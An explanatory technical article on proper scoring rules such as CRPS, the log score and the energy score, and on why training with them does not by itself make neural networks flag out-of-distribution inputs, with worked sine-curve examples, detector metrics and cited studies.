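# Does Training with CRPS and Other Proper Scoring Rules Help Neural Networks Recognise Out-of-Distribution Inputs?

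## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training tunes the weights to fit the network's outputs to a set of examples, using a loss, which is a rule that compares each output with what happened and returns a penalty. Some losses score a single predicted number or label, while others score a whole probability distribution over the possible outcomes. A loss of the second kind is called a proper scoring rule if predicting the true distribution minimises the expected penalty. A leading example is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure in weather forecasting. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training inputs. Many researchers have hoped that networks trained to output distributions would handle such inputs better than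 networks trained to output one number.

Neural networks can perform much worse on inputs unlike their training data. In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) trained sign-reading networks on daytime photographs from Indian roads and tested them on photographs taken after dark. One network, YOLO-TS, scored 5.31% at locating the signs (mean average precision, which counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one well enough). When the researchers mixed in an equal number of night photographs, the score rose to 91.82%. The gap was smaller for naming signs already cropped out of the picture, where accuracy was 71.81% with daytime training and 93.92% with the mixture.

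Mishra and Lone measured only whether the networks were right. A carmaker would also like to know whether the networks' outputs indicate uncertainty at night. A well-known source of the hope that they might is *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016). They proposed training several networks with a proper scoring rule and averaging their predictions. They argued that a network tested on a completely different dataset should output high uncertainty because the new inputs lie far from the training data.

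### Detection and robustness

The network could handle the night-time picture well in two separate ways. Its output could show that the picture is unfamiliar, so that the car slows down or hands over control. This is OOD detection, which gives every input a score and flags those above a threshold. The network could also be robust, meaning that it reads the sign correctly anyway, or at least attaches sensible probabilities to its guesses.

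It is easy to assume that these come as a package. They don't. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes a pipeline that picked out the night images in two test sets with 100% accuracy. The pipeline's model for ordinary conditions, trained on the Cityscapes street scenes, labelled the pixels of those same images very badly, with overlap scores of 11.46 and 19.17 out of 100. A companion model trained on adverse conditions reached 50.56 and 55.84. (That companion also took part in the sorting, so night was hardly new to the pipeline, and a detector without such help would likely do worse than 100%.)

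The reverse also happens. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) sets up a problem with two input features, both usually within a few units of zero, where only the sign of the first feature affects the label. The point (1, 1000) is far outside the usual range, but a network that has learned to ignore the second feature gives it the same output as (1, 0). Ignoring that feature keeps the prediction as good as before if the old rule still holds, but it also removes the evidence that the input is unusual.

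So the two goals can conflict. For example, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier to be maximally unsure on a set of outlier pictures. Detection improved on most of their benchmarks for new classes, but accuracy on altered versions of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

A model can also perform well on unfamiliar inputs. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, yet *Beyond the record* (2026) found that the ones that forecast a range of outcomes beat leading physics-based systems on most of the variables and lead times it examined, even when conditions went beyond local historical records. This is evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show whether the same models would flag a record-breaking day as unusual.

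### A noisy curve, measured on part of the axis

A small example illustrates most of the terms. It is adapted from the sine curve in Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The inputs x are spread evenly between −π and π, and each outcome y equals sin x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. There are no data outside this range of inputs.

A point prediction is a single value with no stated uncertainty. At x = π/2, where the sine peaks, the best point prediction is 1.0. A predictive distribution is the probability distribution over outcomes that a network outputs for one input. At x = π/2, the correct predictive distribution is a Gaussian centred on 1.0 with standard deviation 0.2, which puts 90% of its probability between 0.67 and 1.33.

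How do you train a network to output the right distribution, when each training example supplies only one outcome? This is the job of the scoring rule. Write S(P, y) for the penalty when the network outputs distribution P and outcome y occurs, and S(P, Q) for the average penalty when outcomes really follow Q. In the definition of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the rule is proper if

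S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. In words, no output has a lower average penalty than the truth, and under a strictly proper rule every other output has a higher one.

A small change to a proper scoring rule can make it improper. At x = 0.105 on the example curve, y is positive 70% of the time. Suppose a network outputs a probability p that y will be positive, and the penalty is the squared difference between p and what happened (1 if y is positive, 0 if not). This is the Brier score. The average penalty is 0.21 for an output of 0.7, which is the lowest possible, and 0.30 for an output of 1. With the absolute difference instead, the average penalty is 0.42 for an output of 0.7 but only 0.30 for an output of 1, so training would push the network towards false certainty.

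CRPS extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes by summing the squared gap over every possible threshold, where the Brier calculation used only zero. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability or density at the observed outcome, is also strictly proper. It is the usual training loss for classifiers, under the name cross-entropy. An ordinary image classifier therefore already trains with a proper scoring rule, so the contrast between point predictions and distributions applies mainly to networks that predict numbers.

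Researchers distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that would remain even if you knew the true conditional distribution, here the noise of 0.2. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that distribution due to a lack of data. It is large at x = 5, where there are no measurements, but plenty of measurements between −π and π will shrink it nearly to nothing there. The distinction depends on what you measure, which *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) illustrates with a coin flip. The uncertainty is aleatoric if you cannot see the throw. If you record the throw exactly, physics determines the result, so any remaining uncertainty is epistemic and comes from ignorance of the physics, which data can remove.

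The hope that proper scoring rules help networks recognise OOD inputs concerns epistemic uncertainty. It requires the predictive distribution to widen away from the training data, although the loss measures the network's predictions only on those data.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A network is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. A network that ignores x and always outputs the overall distribution of y across the training range is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. A strictly proper scoring rule would penalise it for not using the information x gives about y.

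### Calibrated here, arbitrary there

Suppose two networks have learned the example perfectly, so that between −π and π each outputs a Gaussian centred on sin x with standard deviation 0.2. Beyond π both centre their output on zero, but the narrow network keeps the standard deviation at 0.2, while the wide network's jumps to 1.0.

On data like the training data, the two networks have the same calibration and the same average penalty under every scoring rule. If the sine continues, outcomes at x = 5 cluster around −0.96. The narrow network's 90% interval there runs from −0.33 to 0.33 and contains fewer than one outcome in a thousand, while the wide network's runs from −1.64 to 1.64 and contains practically all of them. The wide network is the one people want, but the loss gives it no advantage. If the true curve instead goes flat after π, the narrow network's prediction is the right one.

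Henning uses the example of predicting a car's steering angle from a camera image. The true relation between the two is defined only for images that can occur, and many hypotheses that agree on those images differ on others. Valdenegro-Toro says the learned noise level is valid only inside the training set, and that there is no reason to expect it to generalise.

Real networks show this problem. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues (2019) that tests networks on increasingly corrupted images. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the corruption got worse, whereas an ideal network would have lowered its confidence to match its falling accuracy. This happened with every uncertainty method tested, though the gap widened least for deep ensembles (several networks trained separately from different starting weights).

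### Three ways for the world to change

"Unlike the training data" covers several situations, and a detector has very different prospects in each.

The input can be new while the relation between input and output stays the same, which is usually called covariate shift or feature shift. Examples are x = 5 when the sine continues there, and a familiar road sign seen after dark. In these cases a correct prediction exists and a good enough network could make it, so detection and robustness are both sensible goals.

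The correct label may be a class that was absent from training, which Li and colleagues call semantic shift. If a classifier that knows only cats and dogs is shown an airplane, none of its available answers is correct, so it can't be accurate and the remaining goal is to detect that the input is unfamiliar. They warn, however, that the classifier's uncertainty measures doubt between cat and dog. An airplane may happen to share whatever features separate the two, and the output is then confident and wrong. The opposite error occurs when a blurry animal halfway between cat and dog yields high uncertainty even though it is familiar.

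The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs look the same. For example, after someone recalibrates the instrument, outcomes at x = 1 might cluster around 0.5 instead of 0.84. Valdenegro-Toro mentions cold-like symptoms, which meant something different during the COVID-19 pandemic than before it. No score that a fixed network computes from the input alone can detect such a change, because the input is not unusual. Detecting it requires new outcomes.

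OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data are called near-OOD, and those that clearly differ from it are called far-OOD. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, photographs from the similar CIFAR-100 collection are near-OOD and the handwritten digits of MNIST are far-OOD. A detector may be excellent at detecting the MNIST digits but mediocre at detecting the CIFAR-100 photographs.

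### Grading a detector

Suppose a detector uses the predicted standard deviation as its score, and someone tries it on ten inputs, five familiar and five not.

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.24, 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.22, 0.35, 0.50, 0.80, 1.10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores above a random familiar one. The unfamiliar input scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. Guessing would give 50%.

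To compute FPR95, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs are classed as familiar, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that are also classed as familiar. With only five familiar inputs, 95% means all of them, so the threshold must be just above 0.60. Three of the five unfamiliar inputs fall below it, so the FPR95 is 60%. Other authors set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and measure the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. On these ten scores, that gives two false alarms in five, or 40%. A quoted FPR95 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

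The familiar input that scores 0.60 accounts for most of the detector's errors. The noise may be larger at that x, in which case the network's wide output distribution is correct and should not be treated as a sign of unfamiliarity. Lowering that score to 0.25 raises the AUROC to 92% and reduces the FPR95 (in the convention of Li and colleagues) to 20%.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying all ten standard deviations by a hundred would change neither measure, even though the standard deviations would then be far too large to describe the uncertainty in the outcome. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration or the quality of the predictions on unfamiliar inputs. It also doesn't account for how rare such inputs are in use, so *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve when they are scarce.

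### Why AI safety researchers want the signal

The question is of interest partly because people want machines whose failures are visible. A more specific worry concerns optimisation. Suppose developers train a model to rate how good people would judge a situation to be, and then let another system search for situations with high ratings. The search will move away from the training examples towards the highest ratings, including some that are high only by mistake. A concept that a network has learned internally has the same problem. It tracks something real over some range of situations, called its domain of validity, and a strong enough search may go outside that range. If error bars widened at the edge of the range, they could be used to decide where the search should stop or which cases people should label next.

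This is harder than flagging night photographs, because the search itself produces the unfamiliar inputs. The standard definitions also may not fit, since aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both assume a true outcome, and there is no agreed set of correct labels for human values.

In an early study of language models, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave (2022) tested ensembles of models that predict human preferences. The combined predictions were well calibrated overall, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty correlated only weakly with the actual errors, and using it to choose new training examples worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave suspected that the ensemble members were too similar for their disagreement to indicate errors, because they were all fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model.

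## Choosing a loss: squared error, log score, CRPS and energy score

The choice of loss determines what a network has to output. Squared error needs only one number. The log score and CRPS need a distribution, which the network can supply as the parameters of a formula or as a set of random draws. The energy score extends CRPS to several outcomes at once. Each loss is lowest on average when the network's answer is correct, so in practice the losses differ mainly in which mistakes they penalise heavily and how easily training gets stuck.

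### Squared error and the missing spread

Squared error is (y − m)², where m is the network's output. Averaged over the outcomes that can follow a given input, it equals the variance of those outcomes plus the squared distance between m and their mean. The network has no influence on the variance, so its best output is the mean. (With the absolute error |y − m|, the best output is the median.)

Very different distributions can have the same mean. In *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression*, Kelen, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the example of an expected rainfall of 10 mm, which could mean a rainy day with almost exactly 10 mm or a 10% chance of a deadly storm with 100 mm. A network trained with squared error should output 10 in both cases.

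The spread of a predictive distribution can help detect out-of-distribution inputs only if it varies with the input. You could train with squared error and use the average squared error on held-out data as the variance of every prediction. The resulting distributions may be well calibrated overall, but they all have the same spread, so a detector that uses the spread as its score does no better than chance.

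### The Gaussian log score

The usual way to get a varying spread is to give the network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², with a function on the second that keeps it positive. For a Gaussian, the log score is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + a constant.

Dividing the squared error by the variance reduces the penalty for errors when the predicted variance is large, while the ½ log σ² term penalises large variances. For any given μ, the average loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error around μ. The lowest average loss overall is therefore reached when μ and σ² are the true mean and variance.

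This holds even if the outcomes aren't Gaussian. As scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains, the same formula (up to constants), called the Dawid–Sebastiani score, is proper for any forecast with a finite mean and variance. It isn't strictly proper, because the only features of the forecast it uses are the mean and variance. A forecast with two peaks therefore gets the same score as a bell curve with the same mean and variance.

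A mixture density network can represent more distribution shapes. It outputs the weights, means and standard deviations of several Gaussians, and training usually minimises the log score of their weighted sum.

### CRPS, with and without a formula

For a predicted cumulative distribution F and an outcome y,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if y is at most t and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from F.

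In the version with draws, E|X − y| is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. If this were the whole loss, the best prediction would put all its probability on the median. Subtracting ½ E|X − X′|, half the average distance between two draws, rewards spread. The factor of one half makes the two forces balance at the truth. If outcomes really follow a distribution G, the average CRPS works out as

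½ E|Y − Y′| + ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt,

with Y and Y′ drawn independently from G. The network has no influence on ½ E|Y − Y′|, and the integral is zero only when F equals G.

If all the draws are the same, CRPS equals the absolute error. It is therefore in the same units as the outcome, and you can use it to compare a distribution directly with a point prediction.

For a Gaussian the expectations have a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with Φ and φ for the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian,

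CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

The same two-output network can therefore train with either loss, so the two can be compared directly. A single bad measurement has less influence under CRPS than under the log score. In the sine example, where σ is 0.2, the CRPS is 0.29 for an outcome 2 standard deviations from the mean and 1.89 for one 10 standard deviations away, about 6.5 times as much. The squared term in the log score grows 25-fold over the same range.

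### What the wrong width costs

Suppose outcomes follow a standard Gaussian, N(0, 1), and the network gets the mean right but predicts a standard deviation of σ. The difference between a draw and an outcome is then Gaussian with variance 1 + σ², so the expected CRPS is

√(2(1 + σ²)/π) − σ/√π.

The expected log score is log σ + 1/(2σ²), plus a constant. Both expected scores are lowest at σ = 1, and the table gives the extra penalty for other values of σ. The two columns have different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

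| Predicted σ | Extra CRPS | Extra log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a point prediction) | 0.234 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.181 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

Doubling the predicted spread increases CRPS twice as much as halving it does, whereas halving it increases the log score about two and a half times as much as doubling it does. The two scores differ most under extreme overconfidence. As a network's forecast collapses to a point, its CRPS rises by only 0.234, while its log score grows without bound.

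Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that this asymmetry is not limited to the Gaussian. The extra CRPS from predicting F when the truth is G is ∫(F − G)², which stays the same if F and G swap places and doubles if both are stretched by a factor of two. Predicting a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore carries the same penalty as predicting 1 when the truth is 2, which is twice the penalty for predicting 0.5 when the truth is 1. The argument works for every family of distributions that differ only in scale, and a version of it covers the energy score. For the log score, the direction of the asymmetry depends on the family, but for Gaussian, exponential and Laplace distributions the penalty is smaller for overestimating the scale than for underestimating it by the same factor.

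The effect also appears in real forecasts. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani compared the summer temperature maxima from 30 climate models with observations, after correcting the means. Where a model's distribution was too wide, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average CRPS-based distance to the observations fell for all 30 models. Where it was too narrow, they made it too wide by the same factor, and the distance based on the log score fell for all 30. Among ten leading Covid-19 forecasters, the four with the widest distributions ranked an average of two places higher under the log score than under CRPS.

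This asymmetry is a drawback for anyone who chooses CRPS hoping for a cautious network. It doesn't matter if the network can match the true distribution, since both losses have the same minimum. But real networks have limited capacity and data, and developers often stop training early or choose among models by their scores. When all the candidates are somewhat wrong, CRPS tends to favour the overconfident ones.

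The log score does not guarantee cautious predictions either. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that the standard Gaussian training procedure has a reputation for producing variances that are too small. Overfitting can cause this. If the network memorises the training outcomes, its errors on them shrink, and so does the variance that best fits the training data.

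Suppose a forecaster expects the standard deviation, which was 1 in training, to be either 0.5 or 2 in use, with equal chances. The best single Gaussian then has a standard deviation of 1.46 under the log score and about 1.15 under CRPS, so the forecast should be widened under both losses, but less under CRPS. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that widening is the right hedge under the log score for Gaussians and several other families, if the new spread is equally likely to be larger or smaller by any given factor. They find that widening is also the right hedge under CRPS in an example with exponential distributions.

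However, making this hedge requires knowing about the change, and a loss computed only on the training data contains no information about it.

CRPS also gives more weight to noisy data. If the noise is ten times larger in one region of the inputs than in another, the same relative error in the predicted distribution adds ten times as much to the loss there. With the log score, it adds the same amount in both regions. A network of limited capacity trained with CRPS may therefore fit the noisy regions well but the less noisy ones poorly.

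### When a large variance excuses a bad mean

Training with the Gaussian log score can also leave the mean poorly fitted. Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on a sine curve with amplitude 0.4 and very little noise (standard deviation 0.01). With squared error, the network fitted the curve as well as possible after 100,000 updates. With the log score, it still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million.

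The log score is lowest at the true curve, so the problem arises from how training gets there. The network first learns roughly the best straight line and sets its variance to match the large errors around it. Then it begins to fit one part of the curve, and the variance there shrinks. The log score's gradient with respect to the mean is the error divided by the variance, so the well-fitted part now influences training much more than the rest. The network keeps improving its fit there, while the large variance elsewhere means that the log score penalises the remaining errors only lightly.

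Suppose, for example, that a well-fitted point has an error of 0.01 and a predicted standard deviation of 0.01, while a badly fitted point has 0.3 for both. Under the log score, the pull on the mean is 100 at the well-fitted point and 3.3 at the badly fitted one. Under squared error, the pull is stronger at the badly fitted point, at 0.3 compared with 0.01.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues describe the effect as distorted sampling of the data. In their sine example, the log score weighted points in the badly fitted region as if they had a probability of about 1 in 100,000 of being sampled, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling. On a dataset for predicting how an object slides when an agent pushes it, the network predicted high uncertainty for a fraction of the data instead of fitting it well. These were the most important cases because they captured the physical interactions.

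A network with this problem outputs a large variance on inputs that are familiar but hard to fit. An OOD detector that scores inputs by variance will then wrongly flag these inputs as OOD, even if their outcomes have hardly any noise.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's log score by the predicted variance raised to a power β, and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean then becomes the error divided by σ^(2−2β). Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary log score, and β = 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error does. They recommend starting with β = 0.5, which gives the two points in the example above equal influence on the mean.

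On the sliding-object task, β = 0.5 cut the root mean squared error (RMSE) from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as the 0.0068 from squared error. On twelve standard tabular datasets, however, squared error always gave the lowest RMSE or was statistically tied for the lowest. β-NLL with β = 0.5 did so on seven and the ordinary log score on five. So learning the variance still reduced accuracy on some datasets, even with β = 0.5.

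The gradient of the Gaussian CRPS with respect to the predicted mean has size |2Φ(z) − 1|, where z is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. It never exceeds 1 and depends only on this relative error. Both points in the example have an error of one standard deviation, so both have a gradient of size 0.68. This resembles β-NLL with β = 0.5 and suggests that CRPS is less prone to the trap. However, the calculation covers only two points, and a network can still reduce its penalty in a badly fitted region by predicting a wider spread.

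There are several other remedies:

- **Train the mean first.** *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) traces this idea back to 1994. A later version alternates between updating the mean and the variance, but someone has to tune the length of the initial phase. The paper's own approach is to estimate the variance after training, from the network's internal representations.
- **Block the variance from interfering.** *CAAL* (2026) describes a loss called Faithful, in which the variance term can't change the mean or the features that the two outputs share. The mean is then as good as without a variance output, but features learned only for the mean may be poor for predicting the variance.
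- **Change what the network outputs.** In the so-called natural parametrisation, the outputs are the mean divided by the variance and the negative inverse of the variance. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that this stabilised training but could cost accuracy on noise-free data.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) also reports that rewriting the Gaussian loss made training much more stable but required more update steps.

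### Training on random draws

CRPS doesn't need a formula for the predicted distribution, since E|X − y| and E|X − X′| are averages that random draws can estimate. The trick is to feed the network random noise along with the input. For each training example, the network runs n times with the same input and different noise, which gives n draws ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ. The loss is

(1/n) Σ |y − ŷᵢ| − 1/(2n(n − 1)) Σ |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ|,

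where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs. The draws attract towards the outcome and repel each other, and training adjusts the weights until the two forces balance. In principle the network can learn a distribution of any shape this way, although it sees only one outcome per example. In practice it relies on similar inputs having similar distributions.

A common version of the formula divides by 2n² instead of 2n(n − 1). This also counts the distance from each draw to itself, which is always zero, so it shrinks the reward for spread by a factor of (n − 1)/n. For a Gaussian with a true standard deviation of 1, the best prediction under this version has a standard deviation of only 0.38 with two draws, 0.83 with ten and 0.96 with fifty. (Kelen and colleagues, who use the corrected formula, call the resulting models underconfident. But a predicted distribution that is too narrow is overconfident.)

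Comparing every pair of n draws takes time proportional to n². Kelen, Jung and their co-authors sort the draws first, which reduces this to roughly n log n. They also weight each draw, so the network can represent a rare outcome by giving it a low weight instead of drawing it rarely.

For outcomes with several dimensions, the energy score replaces the absolute differences with straight-line distances:

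E‖X − y‖^α − ½ E‖X − X′‖^α, with α between 0 and 2.

Most people use α = 1, which gives CRPS in one dimension. In the limiting case, α = 2, the spread of the draws cancels out, leaving only the squared error of their mean, so the loss no longer depends on the predicted uncertainty. The sorting trick doesn't work in several dimensions, so computing time still grows as n². Some object detectors are trained with the energy score, as is engression, a regression method designed for predicting beyond the training range.

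### How the losses compare on familiar data

Deep networks have been trained with CRPS since at least 2017, when *Photometric redshift estimation via deep learning* used it to train a mixture density network that estimates the redshifts of distant objects from images. Astronomers later trained one ensemble of redshift networks with CRPS and another with the log score. The two ensembles had almost the same CRPS (0.145 and 0.146, respectively) and similarly accurate redshifts, but the one trained with the log score had a better log score (−0.383 against −0.295).

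Kanazawa and Gupta (2022), in *Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification with a Single Deterministic Neural Network*, improved DISCO Nets, a method that trains a network by applying the energy score to its random draws. DISCO Nets appended the noise to the input and needed about 200 noise values to work well on its original task, estimating hand poses. The new version passes a single noise value through a separate layer before merging it with the input. On a test problem, it reached a given loss in 20 passes through the data instead of 150.

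They then compared it with other methods on ten tabular datasets. The noise version reduced the mean absolute error by 8% on average and the RMSE by 10% compared with a network of the same size that had no noise input and was trained to make point predictions, but it required 12.8 times as much computation. It had the best average rank for the log score and came second for CRPS, behind LightGBM, a method based on decision trees.

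The strongest results for CRPS training come from Kelen and colleagues, who tested their method on nine tabular datasets. The most informative comparison is with their own mixture density network, because it can also represent non-Gaussian distributions. With single networks, CRPS training gave a lower RMSE than the mixture network on seven datasets and the same RMSE, to two decimals, on the other two. It also gave a better log score on six of the nine, although the mixture network was trained directly on the log score.

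| Dataset | RMSE, mixture with log score | RMSE, draws with CRPS | Log score, mixture | Log score, draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.17 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Concrete | 5.99 | 5.51 | 3.13 | 3.09 |
| Protein | 3.96 | 3.76 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| Wine | 0.66 | 0.64 | −3.48 | 0.90 |

They attribute the lower RMSE to CRPS explicitly containing the absolute error, whereas the log score improves the mean only indirectly. This is consistent with the diagnosis by Seitzer's group. But the two networks also differ in architecture, so the loss may not explain all of the improvement. CRPS training took about twice as long.

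The log score can reward a useless forecast when outcomes take only a few values. In the wine dataset, outcomes are quality grades with six possible values, and the mixture network placed an extremely narrow Gaussian on each. As these Gaussians narrow, the density at the grades can grow without limit, so the log score can fall without limit even if the network assigns every grade the same probability. CRPS doesn't have this problem because it can't fall below zero.

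Calibration on familiar data is a weaker reason to prefer one loss over another. In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) trained three types of network on 57 tabular datasets. Two predicted mixtures of three Gaussians, one trained with the log score and the other with CRPS, and the third predicted quantiles. A statistical test rejected calibration for the log-score mixtures on 11 datasets.

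They then corrected the networks after training. For each example in a held-out set, you record the probability that the network gave to outcomes at or below the observed one. If the network is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 20% of them fall below 0.1, you relabel the network's 10% point as its 20% point. For all three types of network, corrections of this kind improved calibration more than adding a calibration penalty during training. The correction relies on held-out data that resemble the inputs the network is used on, so it doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar inputs.

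None of these comparisons tests OOD detection. Kelen and colleagues say their method is meant primarily to learn aleatoric uncertainty, and they add an ensemble to account for epistemic uncertainty. Kanazawa and Gupta did run a small experiment outside the training range. They trained four networks on outcomes scattered around three crossing curves, with inputs between −π/2 and π/2. The networks differed only in their activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. All four were about equally accurate inside the training range. Outside it, out to ±5, their predictions differed drastically, and only the network with an oscillating activation function gave the broad distributions one would hope for. The loss alone can't explain this widening, because all four networks were trained with the same one.

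### The options side by side

| Loss | Network output | Lowest average penalty at | Cost | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | One number | True mean | Lowest | No spread that varies with the input; sensitive to outliers |
| Gaussian log score | Mean and variance | True mean and variance | Barely more than squared error | Can neglect hard regions and inflate their variance; sensitive to outliers; exploitable on discrete outcomes |
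| β-NLL | Mean and variance | True mean and variance | Same as the log score | Needs a choice of β; its value is no measure of quality, so monitoring needs the ordinary log score |
| Gaussian CRPS | Mean and standard deviation | True distribution, if Gaussian | Same as the log score | Lenient towards overconfidence; more weight on noisy data |
| CRPS on draws | Any number of draws | True distribution | About twice the time of a mixture network in Kelen's tests | Lenient towards overconfidence; too narrow with the uncorrected formula; no explicit density |
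| Energy score | Draws with several dimensions | True joint distribution | Grows with the square of the number of draws | Same leniency as CRPS; no explicit density |

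## Why a good score on training data does not fix the answer elsewhere

Whichever of these losses you choose, training minimises its average over the training examples. With unlimited data, this average becomes the risk. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, define it in a way that amounts to

risk(h) = ∫ S(h(x), Qₓ) p(x) dx,

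where h(x) is the distribution that the network outputs at input x, Qₓ is the true distribution of outcomes there, S is the average penalty, and p(x) is the density of the training inputs. The central argument follows from this formula:

1. Under a strictly proper rule, S(h(x), Qₓ) is lowest only if h(x) = Qₓ. A network with the lowest possible risk therefore outputs the true distribution wherever p(x) is above zero (apart from isolated inputs with no total probability).
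2. Where p(x) is zero, the output adds nothing to the risk, whatever it is.
3. Two networks can therefore share the lowest possible risk and disagree completely outside the training range, like the narrow and wide networks in the sine example.
4. So something other than the loss must determine the output there. The candidates are the architecture, the starting weights, and regularisation, meaning any extra pressure towards simpler networks.

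More data from the same distribution won't help, because p(x) stays zero at the same inputs. Switching from the log score to CRPS won't help either, because the same predictions minimise both.

A single unit of a network illustrates the fourth step. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Suppose all training inputs lie below x = 2, and one unit computes max(0, x − 3), which the network multiplies by a weight w and adds to its output. The unit outputs zero on every training example, so w has no effect on the loss and keeps its random starting value. With weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, w shrinks instead. Either way, the network's output at x = 5 includes the term 2w, which no training outcome has influenced. A different activation function would give the term a different shape, which is why the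 outputs of Kanazawa and Gupta's four networks agreed inside the training range and diverged outside it.

### Confidence that rises where the data end

Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 2, and the noise falls over that range, with log σ = −0.5x. The network outputs log σ, a common way to keep σ positive, and has learned this relation perfectly. If no ReLU unit switches on or off outside the range, the network continues the same straight line in both directions. The table shows the resulting σ and the σ of a second network trained on data whose noise rises, with log σ = 0.5x.

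| x | σ if noise falls with x | σ if noise rises with x |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (no data) | 4.48 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| 5 (no data) | 0.08 | 12.18 |

The first network becomes more confident as x increases past the training data. If the true noise stays at 0.37 beyond x = 2, the network's 90% interval at x = 5 contains only 29% of the outcomes, even with a perfect mean. A detector that uses σ as its score gives every input above 2 a lower score than every training input, so its AUROC is 0%, which is worse than guessing.

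The second network has an AUROC of 100% on the same test, which uses only inputs above 2. It scores well because its σ continues along a line that happened to slope upwards, not because training on distributions taught it to recognise unfamiliar inputs. At x = −3 its σ is 0.22, lower than anywhere in the training range. If half the unfamiliar inputs came from each side of that range, both networks would have an AUROC of 50%.

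In practice, p(x) is often tiny rather than zero, so the loss still penalises errors there, but only slightly. Suppose that, on average, one training example in 10,000 comes from around x = 5, where the first network outputs a σ of 0.08 and the true value is 0.37. Correcting this error would lower the average log score by 0.0008 and the average CRPS by 0.000005, which is about a thousandth of one percent of the total CRPS. With only 10,000 training examples, there is also a 37% chance that none comes from that region.

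### Why ReLU classifiers grow confident far away

Something similar happens in classifiers. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if you keep scaling up almost any input, a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100%.

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region, each class's score is a linear function of the input. An input that keeps growing in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, so a growing gap pushes the top probability towards 1. With two classes and scores of 2x and x,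 for example, the confidence is 73% at x = 1, 99.3% at x = 5 and 99.995% at x = 10.

The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that no two classes have exactly the same linear coefficients within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. The second is that the inputs can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, although it does apply to unbounded measurements.

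Recalibrating the outputs doesn't solve the problem. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant. If the constant is 2, the network in the example reaches 99.995% confidence at x = 20 instead of x = 10.

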